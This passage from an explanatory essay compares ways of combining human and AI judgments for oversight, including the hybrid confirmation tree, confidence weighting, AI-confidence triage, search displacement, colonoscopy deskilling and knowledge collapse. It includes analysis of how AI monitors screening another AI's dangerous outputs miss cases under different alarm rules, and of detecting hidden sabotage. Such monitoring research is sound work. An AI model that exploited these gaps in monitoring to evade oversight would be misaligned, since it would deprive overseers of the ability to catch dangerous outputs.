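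A devil's advocate could instead argue directly against the AI. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model argued either against an AI's recommendation or against the majority view in the group. This may make it easier for a doubtful overseer to speak up. But an advocate with the same records as the first AI also has no information about the patient's confusion, and if it only makes people more doubtful, it will do harm. In the running example, the AI is right in 800 cases out of 1,000. Suppose overseers would have approved all of its answers, but the advocate persuades them to overturn one in ten, whether right or wrong. They would correct 20 errors and introduce 80. The advocate is useful only if it leads people to overturn wrong answers much more often than right ones, and it can do that only if its challenge makes them think of something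 that the AI didn't have.

Many overseers work alone, so AI can't help them by nudging a quiet colleague or challenging an emerging consensus. Specific questions are the technique that carries over best. GPT-5 had a list of attributes that included mentorship, so it could detect that nobody had mentioned it. Software could similarly ask a nurse about a patient's breathing, pain and alertness before it displays the AI's ranking, and the question about alertness would bring out what she had noticed. This works only if somebody has put alertness on the list. An open question, such as whether anything about the patient worries her, allows for a wider range of observations but does less to prompt her memory.

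A question about alertness might also prompt her to check at the bedside and learn something nobody knew before. Hidden-profile experiments can't test this.

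## The case for judging separately and combining by rule

The remedies so far still leave people to weigh the AI's answer against what they know. The fourth view is that people should judge without seeing the AI's answer, and a fixed rule should then combine their answers with the AI's. People cannot defer to advice they have not seen, so a cascade cannot start, and they do not have to work out how much of the AI's evidence they have already counted.

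### The hybrid confirmation tree

One such rule is the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared with AI-as-advisor. It has three steps:

1. A person and the AI judge the same case, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer judges the case, and her answer is final.

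The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the tiebreaker is right too. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then:

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

With AI-as-advisor, accuracy depends on what a person does when the advice contradicts her first judgment. Let h be the share of correct opposing advice that she accepts, and f the share of incorrect opposing advice that she accepts. If she never changes an answer the AI agrees with, her accuracy is:

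pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of incorrect opposing advice. With the running figures of 70% for a person and 80% for the AI, this gives the following results in 1,000 cases:

| | AI alone | AI-as-advisor | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 200 | 0 | 112 | 98 |
| New errors | 0 | 158 | 72 |
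| Right overall | 80.0% | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| Human judges needed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,380 |

The tree requires a tiebreaker in 380 cases. It is as accurate as adding up the log-odds of the AI and two independent overseers, but it takes 620 fewer judgments because a second overseer judges a case only when the first disagrees with the AI.

The tree gets 72 more cases right than AI-as-advisor. An organisation could gain 46 of those by dropping the overseer and always following the AI, but the other 26 depend on having a second person.

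### Telling good advice from bad

People may do badly with advice because they cannot tell good advice from bad, or because they accept too little of it. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard way of distinguishing how well someone tells two things apart from how readily she says yes. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often has a d′ of zero, and a higher d′ means she is better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A positive c means she tends to reject advice, whether or not it is correct.

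For the average rates, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. These values mean that people were slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and that they leaned towards rejecting advice in general.

Encouraging people to accept more advice would therefore raise their accuracy only slightly. In the running example, if d′ stays at 0.43, a person is most accurate with a c of about −1.26. She then accepts 93% of correct and 85% of incorrect opposing advice, and she is right in 80.4% of cases, barely better than copying the AI. She also corrects only 21 of the AI's 200 errors, down from 112. Teaching overseers to trust a good AI could therefore improve their scores while making them nearly useless as a check on it. She would need a d′ of about 0.9, twice the average, to match the tree's accuracy.

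Which of the two problems matters more depends on the task. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI 87%, so accepting more advice would have been enough to match the tree. When they judged whether book reviews were positive, they were right 88% of the time on their own and the AI 84%, so they would have needed to get much better at recognising bad advice to match the tree. Given the accuracy and advice-taking in each dataset, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised people would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

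### The evidence for the tree

The ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking for skin cancer, endoscopists classifying growths in the colon, and members of the public judging news headlines, deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate than AI-as-advisor in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). In four of the datasets, considered individually, the gain could have been due to chance. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases.

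Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using judgments that people had made without AI. They paired people who had judged the same case and calculated what the rule would have produced. A real tiebreaker would know from being consulted that a colleague and the AI disagreed, which might make her more careful. The first person might be less careful if she knew that somebody else would settle any disagreement. In the comparison, the tree also used a second person's judgment in some cases, while AI-as-advisor never did.

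Four of the datasets included groups that saw explanations, and these groups provide 16 further comparisons, based on 50,390 judgments. Berger and colleagues count 11 wins for the tree, two ties and three losses, but this overstates the tree's success. In three of the wins, the comparison group saw highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews, but not the AI's answer, so the tree had information that they lacked. Of the other eight wins, only the one in a skin cancer study has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

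The tree's three losses, of 6.0, 4.1 and 1.2 points, all came from the hotel reviews, in groups that saw the AI's answer. The smallest difference could easily be chance. A tiebreaker who is right 51% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, so consulting her wastes much of what a good AI contributes.

The tiebreaker's skill matters in other tasks as well. Berger and colleagues took the studies where the same people worked with and without advice and divided those people into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the tree beat AI-as-advisor by 17 points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points when the first person was a high performer. With a low performer as tiebreaker, the tree did one to three points worse than AI-as-advisor. Since most cases never reach the tiebreaker, a hospital could give that role to a senior doctor without taking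 up too much of her time.

### When the AI is wrong

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people without it. This is the most important result for oversight. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice.

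The running figures show the same pattern. Of the AI's 200 errors, a person working alone would avoid 140, a person with advice corrects 112 and the tree corrects 98. People with advice mostly stick to their first answer, which makes them less accurate when the AI is right but preserves 80% of their correct objections. The tree keeps a correct objection only if the tiebreaker independently reaches the same answer, which she does 70% of the time.

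So the tree keeps the first person's judgment independent of the AI but may then discard it, leaving her knowledge unused. This is most likely when she has private information. Suppose the nurse who noticed that a patient was confused ranks him as urgent, and the AI doesn't. A tiebreaker who works from the patient's record won't know about the confusion, and has no more reason than the AI to call the case urgent. The tree counts votes, so it fails here as a vote does in a hidden profile. The ten datasets can't show how large this loss would be, because in most of the tasks people and the AI judged much the same image, text or record.

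Whether the tree is still the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the running example, AI-as-advisor corrects 14 more AI errors than the tree but overturns 86 more right answers, so it is better only if missing an AI error is more than about six times as harmful as overturning a right answer. A better tiebreaker can remove this trade-off. If she is right 85% of the time, the tree corrects 119 AI errors, more than AI-as-advisor does, and its overall accuracy rises to 88.3%.

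The rule can also make one kind of error more likely than another. Suppose an AI monitor and a person separately screen 1,000 outputs of another AI system, 100 of which are dangerous. The monitor correctly classifies 80% of the dangerous outputs and 80% of the safe ones, the person correctly classifies 70% of each, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous outputs caught | False alarms | Right overall |
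|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor decides alone | 80 | 180 | 80.0% |
| The tree | 83 | 157 | 82.6% |
| Both must flag the output | 56 | 54 | 90.2% |
| Either can flag the output | 94 | 396 | 59.8% |

Requiring both the human and the AI to flag an output gives the highest accuracy, because most outputs are safe, but 44 dangerous ones get through. If a flag from either is enough, only six get through, but this produces 396 false alarms. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyse both rules in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and note that requiring agreement can be more accurate for rare conditions, while letting either side raise the alarm can be more accurate for common ones. An overseer trying to prevent rare disasters may still have good reason to let either side raise the alarm, even though that rule is less accurate.

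The tree can be adjusted to trade missed cases against false alarms, because the AI usually produces a probability and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a yes. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), shows how far this choice can shift the errors. At the lowest threshold, the AI flags every case, so the tree clears a case only if both people do. At the highest, the AI flags nothing, so the tree flags a case only if both people do. A hospital that fears missed cancers more than unnecessary biopsies could set the threshold low and accept the extra work for tiebreakers.

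### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The running figures depend on errors being independent, but in the ten datasets they were not. Tiebreakers, who never saw the AI's answer, sided with it in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, but against it in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. Some cases are probably hard for both people and AI, and hiding the advice does not make them easier.

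With these rates in the running example, the tree corrects 66 of the AI's 200 errors instead of 98, and its accuracy falls to 79.6%. That is still better than AI-as-advisor at 75.4%, but no better than the AI alone. The comparison of harms changes even more. AI-as-advisor now corrects 46 more AI errors than the tree and overturns 89 more right answers, so it is preferable if missing an AI error is about twice as harmful as overturning a right answer. Many medical and safety decisions would meet that condition.

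In the companion paper, Berger and colleagues simulated the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

Even when errors are independent, the tree stops improving on the AI once the AI is accurate enough. Two people who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2 × 0.847 = 1.69 in log-odds, the same as an AI that is right 84.5% of the time. A more accurate AI should prevail even when both people disagree with it, but the tree lets them overturn it. An organisation with such an AI therefore needs a reason other than average accuracy to use the tree. Berger and colleagues offer two: laws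 such as the European AI Act require human oversight of high-stakes decisions, and a person can be held accountable in a way that an algorithm cannot.

Campagner and colleagues conclude more generally that a combination's advantage over both of its members depends on whether each can correct the other's errors, which overall accuracy alone does not reveal. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which people intervene less when the AI is much more accurate than they are, so the combination loses corrections that might have made it better than the AI. They also found that a combination can beat both members even if people defer too readily, provided that human and AI errors are different enough.

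The amount of evidence a person shares with the AI also affects whether she should see its advice at all. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person prone to correlation neglect, the mistake that also misled the radiologists. If she and the AI share little evidence, seeing the advice helps her even when the AI is weak. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes her judgments worse, so it is best withheld until the AI improves. If they share most of their evidence, she should never see the advice, and should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide in her place.

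This counts against the view that people should never see AI advice. An overseer who shares little evidence with the AI has the most to add, and in this model she is also the one who can safely look at its answer. But Amin and colleagues compare only a person alone, an AI alone and a person with advice. They do not consider combining separate judgments, which could use a weak AI's information without exposing anyone to double counting.

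### Weighing judgments by confidence

The tree gives every judgment one vote, however sure the person is, which can lower accuracy. The nurse from the cascade example is right 84% of the time without a tiebreaker if she overturns the AI only when her evidence is strong. In a tree with a tiebreaker who is right 70% of the time, accuracy is 82.6%, because her vote counts the same whether she is nearly certain or has only a vague suspicion.

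A statistical rule can take confidence into account. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A Bayesian model combined each person's answer with the probabilities from an image classifier. For the most distorted photographs, combining only the two answers gave an accuracy of 63.6%. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, while adding the classifier's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. Accuracy reached 74.8% when the model used both confidence ratings and corrected for the categories that the person and the classifier each tended to confuse.

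Steyvers and colleagues also found that the correlation between judgments was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers. A person and a classifier could therefore do better together than two people or two classifiers, but only if their accuracy was similar. When one was much more accurate, pairing it with another of its own kind helped more.

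Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found a simpler method that worked at least as well. It counts each judge's confidence as positive for one answer and negative for the other, multiplies it by a weight learned from past cases, and adds up the results. Apart from the learned weights, this is much like adding log-odds. In one test, neuroscientists and language models tried to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of models, although the models were more accurate than the people. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer helped reliably.

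That test used versions of Llama 2, which much better models have since replaced. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models available because a person has little to add when the machine is far better, and they expect the benefit to shrink if models keep improving.

Unlike the tree, these methods need past cases with known answers, though they may not need many. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) fitted a similar rule for image classification with as few as ten. Meaningful confidence ratings may be harder to obtain. In the experiment with photographs of faces, people were often far too confident, and a rule that relied on their stated confidence would have done badly.

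### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Cases can also be divided between AI and people according to the AI's confidence, which saves human time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied this to a real oversight task, checking the facts in 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. The AI was right in 87.7% of cases, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But in the 280 cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote in those cases and the AI's answer in the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little,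 but combining the judgments at a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. So people can use the evidence an AI finds and still form their own conclusions.

However, this rule has the same drawback as automating the X-rays on which the AI is confident. The reported figures imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences above the threshold, where nobody could correct them. In the tree, somebody judges every case and can object even when the AI is confident and wrong, although the objection succeeds only if the tiebreaker agrees.

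The gains were much smaller on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rules with more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks covered expert knowledge, fact-finding, reading long documents and spotting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination reached 69.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached just under 78%. Experts might have added more, especially on questions that called for specialist knowledge.

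The deception tasks are the closest to the oversight of AI systems, and the rules had the least useful information there, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet in two of the three sets of deception tasks, people and the AI tended to miss different things. In one, people were better at noticing signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for other signals of when the AI is wrong, such as patterns in its internal activity, because a rule based on its stated confidence can't identify which of these cases need a person.

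## Does advice stop people from looking for themselves?

A rule for combining judgments can use only the evidence people have gathered. In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave participants the facts. At work, people often see the AI's answer first and then decide how much more to find out. A nurse who sees a low urgency score can check on the patient or move on to the next one.

People who worry about displacement expect her to move on and miss something. People who think AI is underused reply that she would have learned nothing new from most of the checks she skips. Either side could be right about a particular check, depending on what she would have found, how much time or money it would have taken, and who else would have used the result.

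### How advice changes a search

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives AI advice, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, chooses how much more evidence to collect, and then acts. Collecting evidence takes effort, and how much depends on how much uncertainty the evidence removes. She collects more only if the expected improvement in her decision justifies the effort.

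The model defines decision quality as the expected payoff of her final action before subtracting the cost of her search. Let G(μ) be the quality she reaches if she starts from beliefs μ and searches as much as suits her. Without AI, she starts from μ₀. With AI, she receives advice y with probability α(y), which moves her beliefs to μ(y). The advice therefore changes decision quality by:

ΔG = Σ α(y) G(μ(y)) − G(μ₀)

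Chen, Lin and Huang prove that ΔG is never negative when there are two possible states, such as ill and well, whatever the actions and payoffs. With three states, ΔG can be negative.

Advice is safe when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. Suppose a doctor starts with a 30% probability that a patient is ill. She keeps testing until the probability falls to 10%, when she sends him home, or rises to 80%, when she treats him. Advice changes her starting probability but not these thresholds. If it moves her to 50%, she still tests until she reaches 10% or 80%. If it moves her to 90%, she stops at once, but she is already more certain that he is ill than testing would have made her.

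In the running example, which has only two states (yes and no), an overseer who reasons correctly makes no worse decisions if she searches less because of the AI. But she leaves less evidence for others, and the theorem assumes that she knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and overseers working alone search until they are 75% sure. An AI that is right 80% of the time takes them past that threshold, so they stop searching and their accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. If an update then lowers the AI's accuracy to 60% without their knowledge, their accuracy also falls to 60%, and none of them is gathering the evidence that would reveal the fault.

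### A correct warning that ends a useful search

Chen, Lin and Huang illustrate the three-state problem with a doctor deciding whether to treat. Not treating always has a payoff of 0.

| Patient's state | Probability | Payoff of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Treating everyone would yield 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 per patient, so a doctor who could not run tests would treat nobody. In the example, the cost of testing equals the resulting reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p ln p. A doctor who would otherwise not treat should then run some tests if the average of e^payoff across the possible states is above 1. Here the average is 0.3e¹ + 0.6e⁻³ + 0.1e³ = 2.85, so she tests. The severe cases contribute 2.01 of that total and are her main reason for testing.

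Now an AI tells her, always correctly, whether each patient is severe. She treats the severe patients immediately. Each of the others has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being someone treatment would harm. Their average e^payoff is e¹/3 + 2e⁻³/3 = 0.94, which is below 1, so she neither tests nor treats them.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
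| Severe patients treated, out of 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk patients treated, out of 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Patients harmed by treatment, out of 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Decision quality | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of testing | 244 | 0 |
| Quality minus cost | 120 | 300 |

Decision quality falls by about 18%, even though the AI is never wrong and the doctor responds sensibly. The AI's information adds 43 points because she treats 14 additional patients with severe illness. But she also stops testing the rest, which loses 107 points because her tests for severe illness also found many low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment.

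Testing those 900 patients as before would recover the 107 points, but would take 141 points of the doctor's effort. Stopping makes sense if she can spend that effort on something equally valuable, but if the hospital cares much more about treating patients than about sparing her tedious work, it has lost information it would have wanted her to find. Under this measure of effort, advice never leaves the doctor herself worse off once her effort is counted, though Chen, Lin and Huang give an example with a different measure in which it does.

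### Why better advice can harm before it helps

Suppose the AI at first covers only half the patients, chosen at random. The doctor tests the other half as before, so decision quality is the average of 364 and 300, or 332. When the AI covers everyone, quality falls to 300, so the better information from wider coverage has so far made decisions worse.

The developers then improve the AI so that it gives some patients a complete diagnosis. If every patient got one, the doctor would treat all the low-risk and severe patients and nobody else, and quality would be 600. If a share q of patients get one, quality is 300 + 300q, which exceeds the original 364 only when q is above about 21%. Below that share, the advice is informative enough to stop the doctor from looking but not enough to replace what she would have found. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that whenever some advice lowers decision quality,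 advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it.

Many decisions don't have this problem. Under the entropy cost, advice never lowers quality when the task is to name the right category and every category matters equally, or when there are only three categories, even if they differ in importance. With four categories that differ in importance, advice can draw attention to the wrong distinction. In one example, correctly identifying any of three urgent categories is worth 30 points, and identifying the fourth, routine category is worth 5. Advice that a case is probably routine leads the person to put some of her effort into recognising routine cases and less into telling the urgent ones apart. The loss is only about 0.6%, and we can't tell from the model how often people face decisions like this or the doctor's.

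### Fact-checkers who could search the web

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (paper revised August 2026) measured how much people looked for information themselves. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win a further prize for accurate probabilities. They could search the web, and they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no web access, so a search could turn up evidence that it lacked.

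People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate of the chance it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. Some of that difference could arise because statements that are easy for an AI are also easy for people. The second stage, with 2,000 other participants, allows a fairer test because it compares statements shown with the AI's estimate to statements shown without it.

| AI's probability that the statement was true | Change in time when people saw it | Change in use of outside sources |
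|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −6.4 points |

Overall, average time fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and people reported using an outside source for 63% of statements, down from 69%. Advice therefore caused people to gather less information, mostly when the AI was confident.

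People seem to have learned almost as much for themselves when they saw the AI's estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how often people would have been right using only the evidence they had gathered themselves. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered this by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where the AI was confident that a statement was false, the drop was 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3, which may be a real loss. They assumed that time, clicks and reported searches capture all of a person's effort, so their method would miss someone who spent the same time but paid less attention.

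People also gave the AI too little weight. Whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by copying it. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and this overconfidence was worst when they had not consulted an outside source. An AI can therefore lead people to search less for information even while they trust their own limited knowledge too much.

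### What automation does to the evidence

The second stage compared several ways of dividing the work. "Confident cases" are those where the AI's probability was far enough from 50% that automation looked better than human judgment. The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no AI estimate | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
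| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

After the AI took over the confident cases, showing people its estimates for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Even the best possible rule for combining the AI's estimates with people's advised judgments would have reached only 75.3%.

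The results support both the worry that AI advice displaces people's own searches and the view that people underuse AI. People searched least when the AI was confident, and its confident mistakes are the ones they most need to find. But the skipped searches would rarely have helped, and people lowered accuracy in those cases by overruling the AI. Both views can be right because the first is about how much evidence people gather and the second is about how they weigh it.

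In the same table, showing people the AI's estimates reduced the time they spent by 8%, while automating the confident cases and hiding the estimates for the rest reduced it by two-thirds. But as with the automated X-rays, automation leaves nobody checking the AI's confident mistakes, which by the reported figures made up roughly eight statements in every hundred.

The effect of advice on effort also varies between tasks. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, and a less precise AI led to better decisions overall. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky contrast this with their fact-checking task, where more precise predictions always helped on average. The model of searching after advice also implies that less searching should do no harm in this task, at least for someone who reasons correctly, because a true-or-false question has only two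 possible answers.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. People who saw its estimates and made every decision would be right 83.0% of the time. The best division of cases between people and Sol would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Sol is probably better than these figures suggest, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Since people search least when the model is confident, the small loss measured with GPT-4o may understate the loss with successors that are confident more often.

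### Doctors' skill after months with an AI

Skipping a search may do little harm today but deprive people of practice. If they lose the skill, they may miss things even when they do look. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software for marking suspected growths on the screen. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and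 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). They had no advice to defer to in these examinations, so if AI caused the fall, they must have become worse at looking for growths or less diligent about it.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and came for a somewhat different mix of reasons. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and reason for referral, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

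With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%. They might have lost skill that the software only partly replaced, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas. A comparison with clinics that never received the software could have helped separate these explanations, but the study included none. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after.

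In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their skill to other tasks. With software checking every frame, they could give more attention to exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding what to remove. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if doctors can still work when the software is absent or misleading, which is the ability an overseer needs most. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, and suggests that the doctors were waiting for the AI's markings. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

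A later trial in Norway found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some before they had AI, some while they used it, and some after it was taken away. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
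|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, but not between patients, neither group's detection rate had changed measurably from before AI to after it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high afterwards, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The comparable estimate from Poland was 0.70, so the Norwegian result makes a loss of that size unlikely among those doctors but does not rule out a smaller one. This trial also lacked a group that never used AI, and its measure excluded the smallest polyps. Both studies could be right if any loss was limited to small polyps, which are easy to miss, but neither tested that directly.

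### Who adds to what everyone knows

A profession also depends on general knowledge that its members build up together. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice could erode it. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease usually develops, and knowledge of the particular case. Someone who studies a case learns about it and also adds a little to general knowledge. Most of the benefit of adding to general knowledge goes to other people, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how much effort to make. Banerjee's diners likewise ignored what their choices would teach the people behind them.

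The AI gives advice about particular cases, which improves decisions immediately but gives people less reason to study, so they add less to general knowledge. General knowledge makes it easier to learn from a case, so when there is less of it, studying is less rewarding and people study even less.

AI advice could cause a profession's general knowledge to keep shrinking, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a tenth of that knowledge goes out of date each year, so the profession's members must add 10 units a year to maintain a stock of 100. With AI advice they add only 8, and the stock falls towards 80. At 80, studying is less rewarding, so they add only 6, which can sustain a stock of just 60. The decline continues unless people's effort stops falling as the stock shrinks.

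Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people's effort responds strongly enough to advice, society can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none. As the AI becomes more accurate, society needs a larger initial stock of it to avoid collapse, and beyond some level of accuracy collapse is unavoidable. Welfare is therefore highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. In the treatment example, a sufficiently good AI made the doctor's search unnecessary. But the AI in Acemoglu and colleagues' model provides information about particular cases without creating general knowledge, so it never replaces what people stop producing.

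One remedy in the model is to deliberately make the advice less precise. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on such AI, to let general knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Sharing human knowledge more effectively also helps, without making anyone's advice worse. However, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI that pools knowledge cannot reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. In their model, separate systems trained on local or specialised data do better than a single global one.

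*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the central result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured for this purpose, and on the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is already doubtful, since AI helps scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out. They also analyse a version in which AI generates some new general knowledge. If this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human learning, better advice can still push society into a low-knowledge state, but the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so no older people whose presence could make knowledge more stable.

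*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The fall alone does not show how much knowledge programmers have lost. The number of posts falls by one when an AI answers a question that the site has already answered many times, which saves effort and harms nobody. It also falls by one when a programmer solves a new problem with an AI and never posts the solution, which leaves her better off but deprives other programmers of what she learned.

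In the fact-checking experiment, people reduced their effort modestly, which gives a rough indication of the size of the effect. But participants spent less than an hour on trivia for small payments. They had no skills to maintain and no colleagues who would later need their findings, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a profession would do over ten years.

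## What the meta-analyses show, and how to tell lost knowledge from discarded error

When AI advice changes a person's answer or cuts short her search, oversight improves if she gives up a mistake, but gets worse if she gives up a fact or judgment that could have corrected the AI. People who worry about AI displacing human knowledge tend to assume that she lost knowledge, while people who think AI is underused tend to assume that she discarded an error. The accuracy of a human-AI team is often consistent with either explanation.

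### The average of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The researchers checked the resulting 370 comparisons for augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, and for synergy, a stricter benchmark where the team does better than whichever of the two is better alone.

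The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average − benchmark's average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below the benchmark. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

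| Team compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
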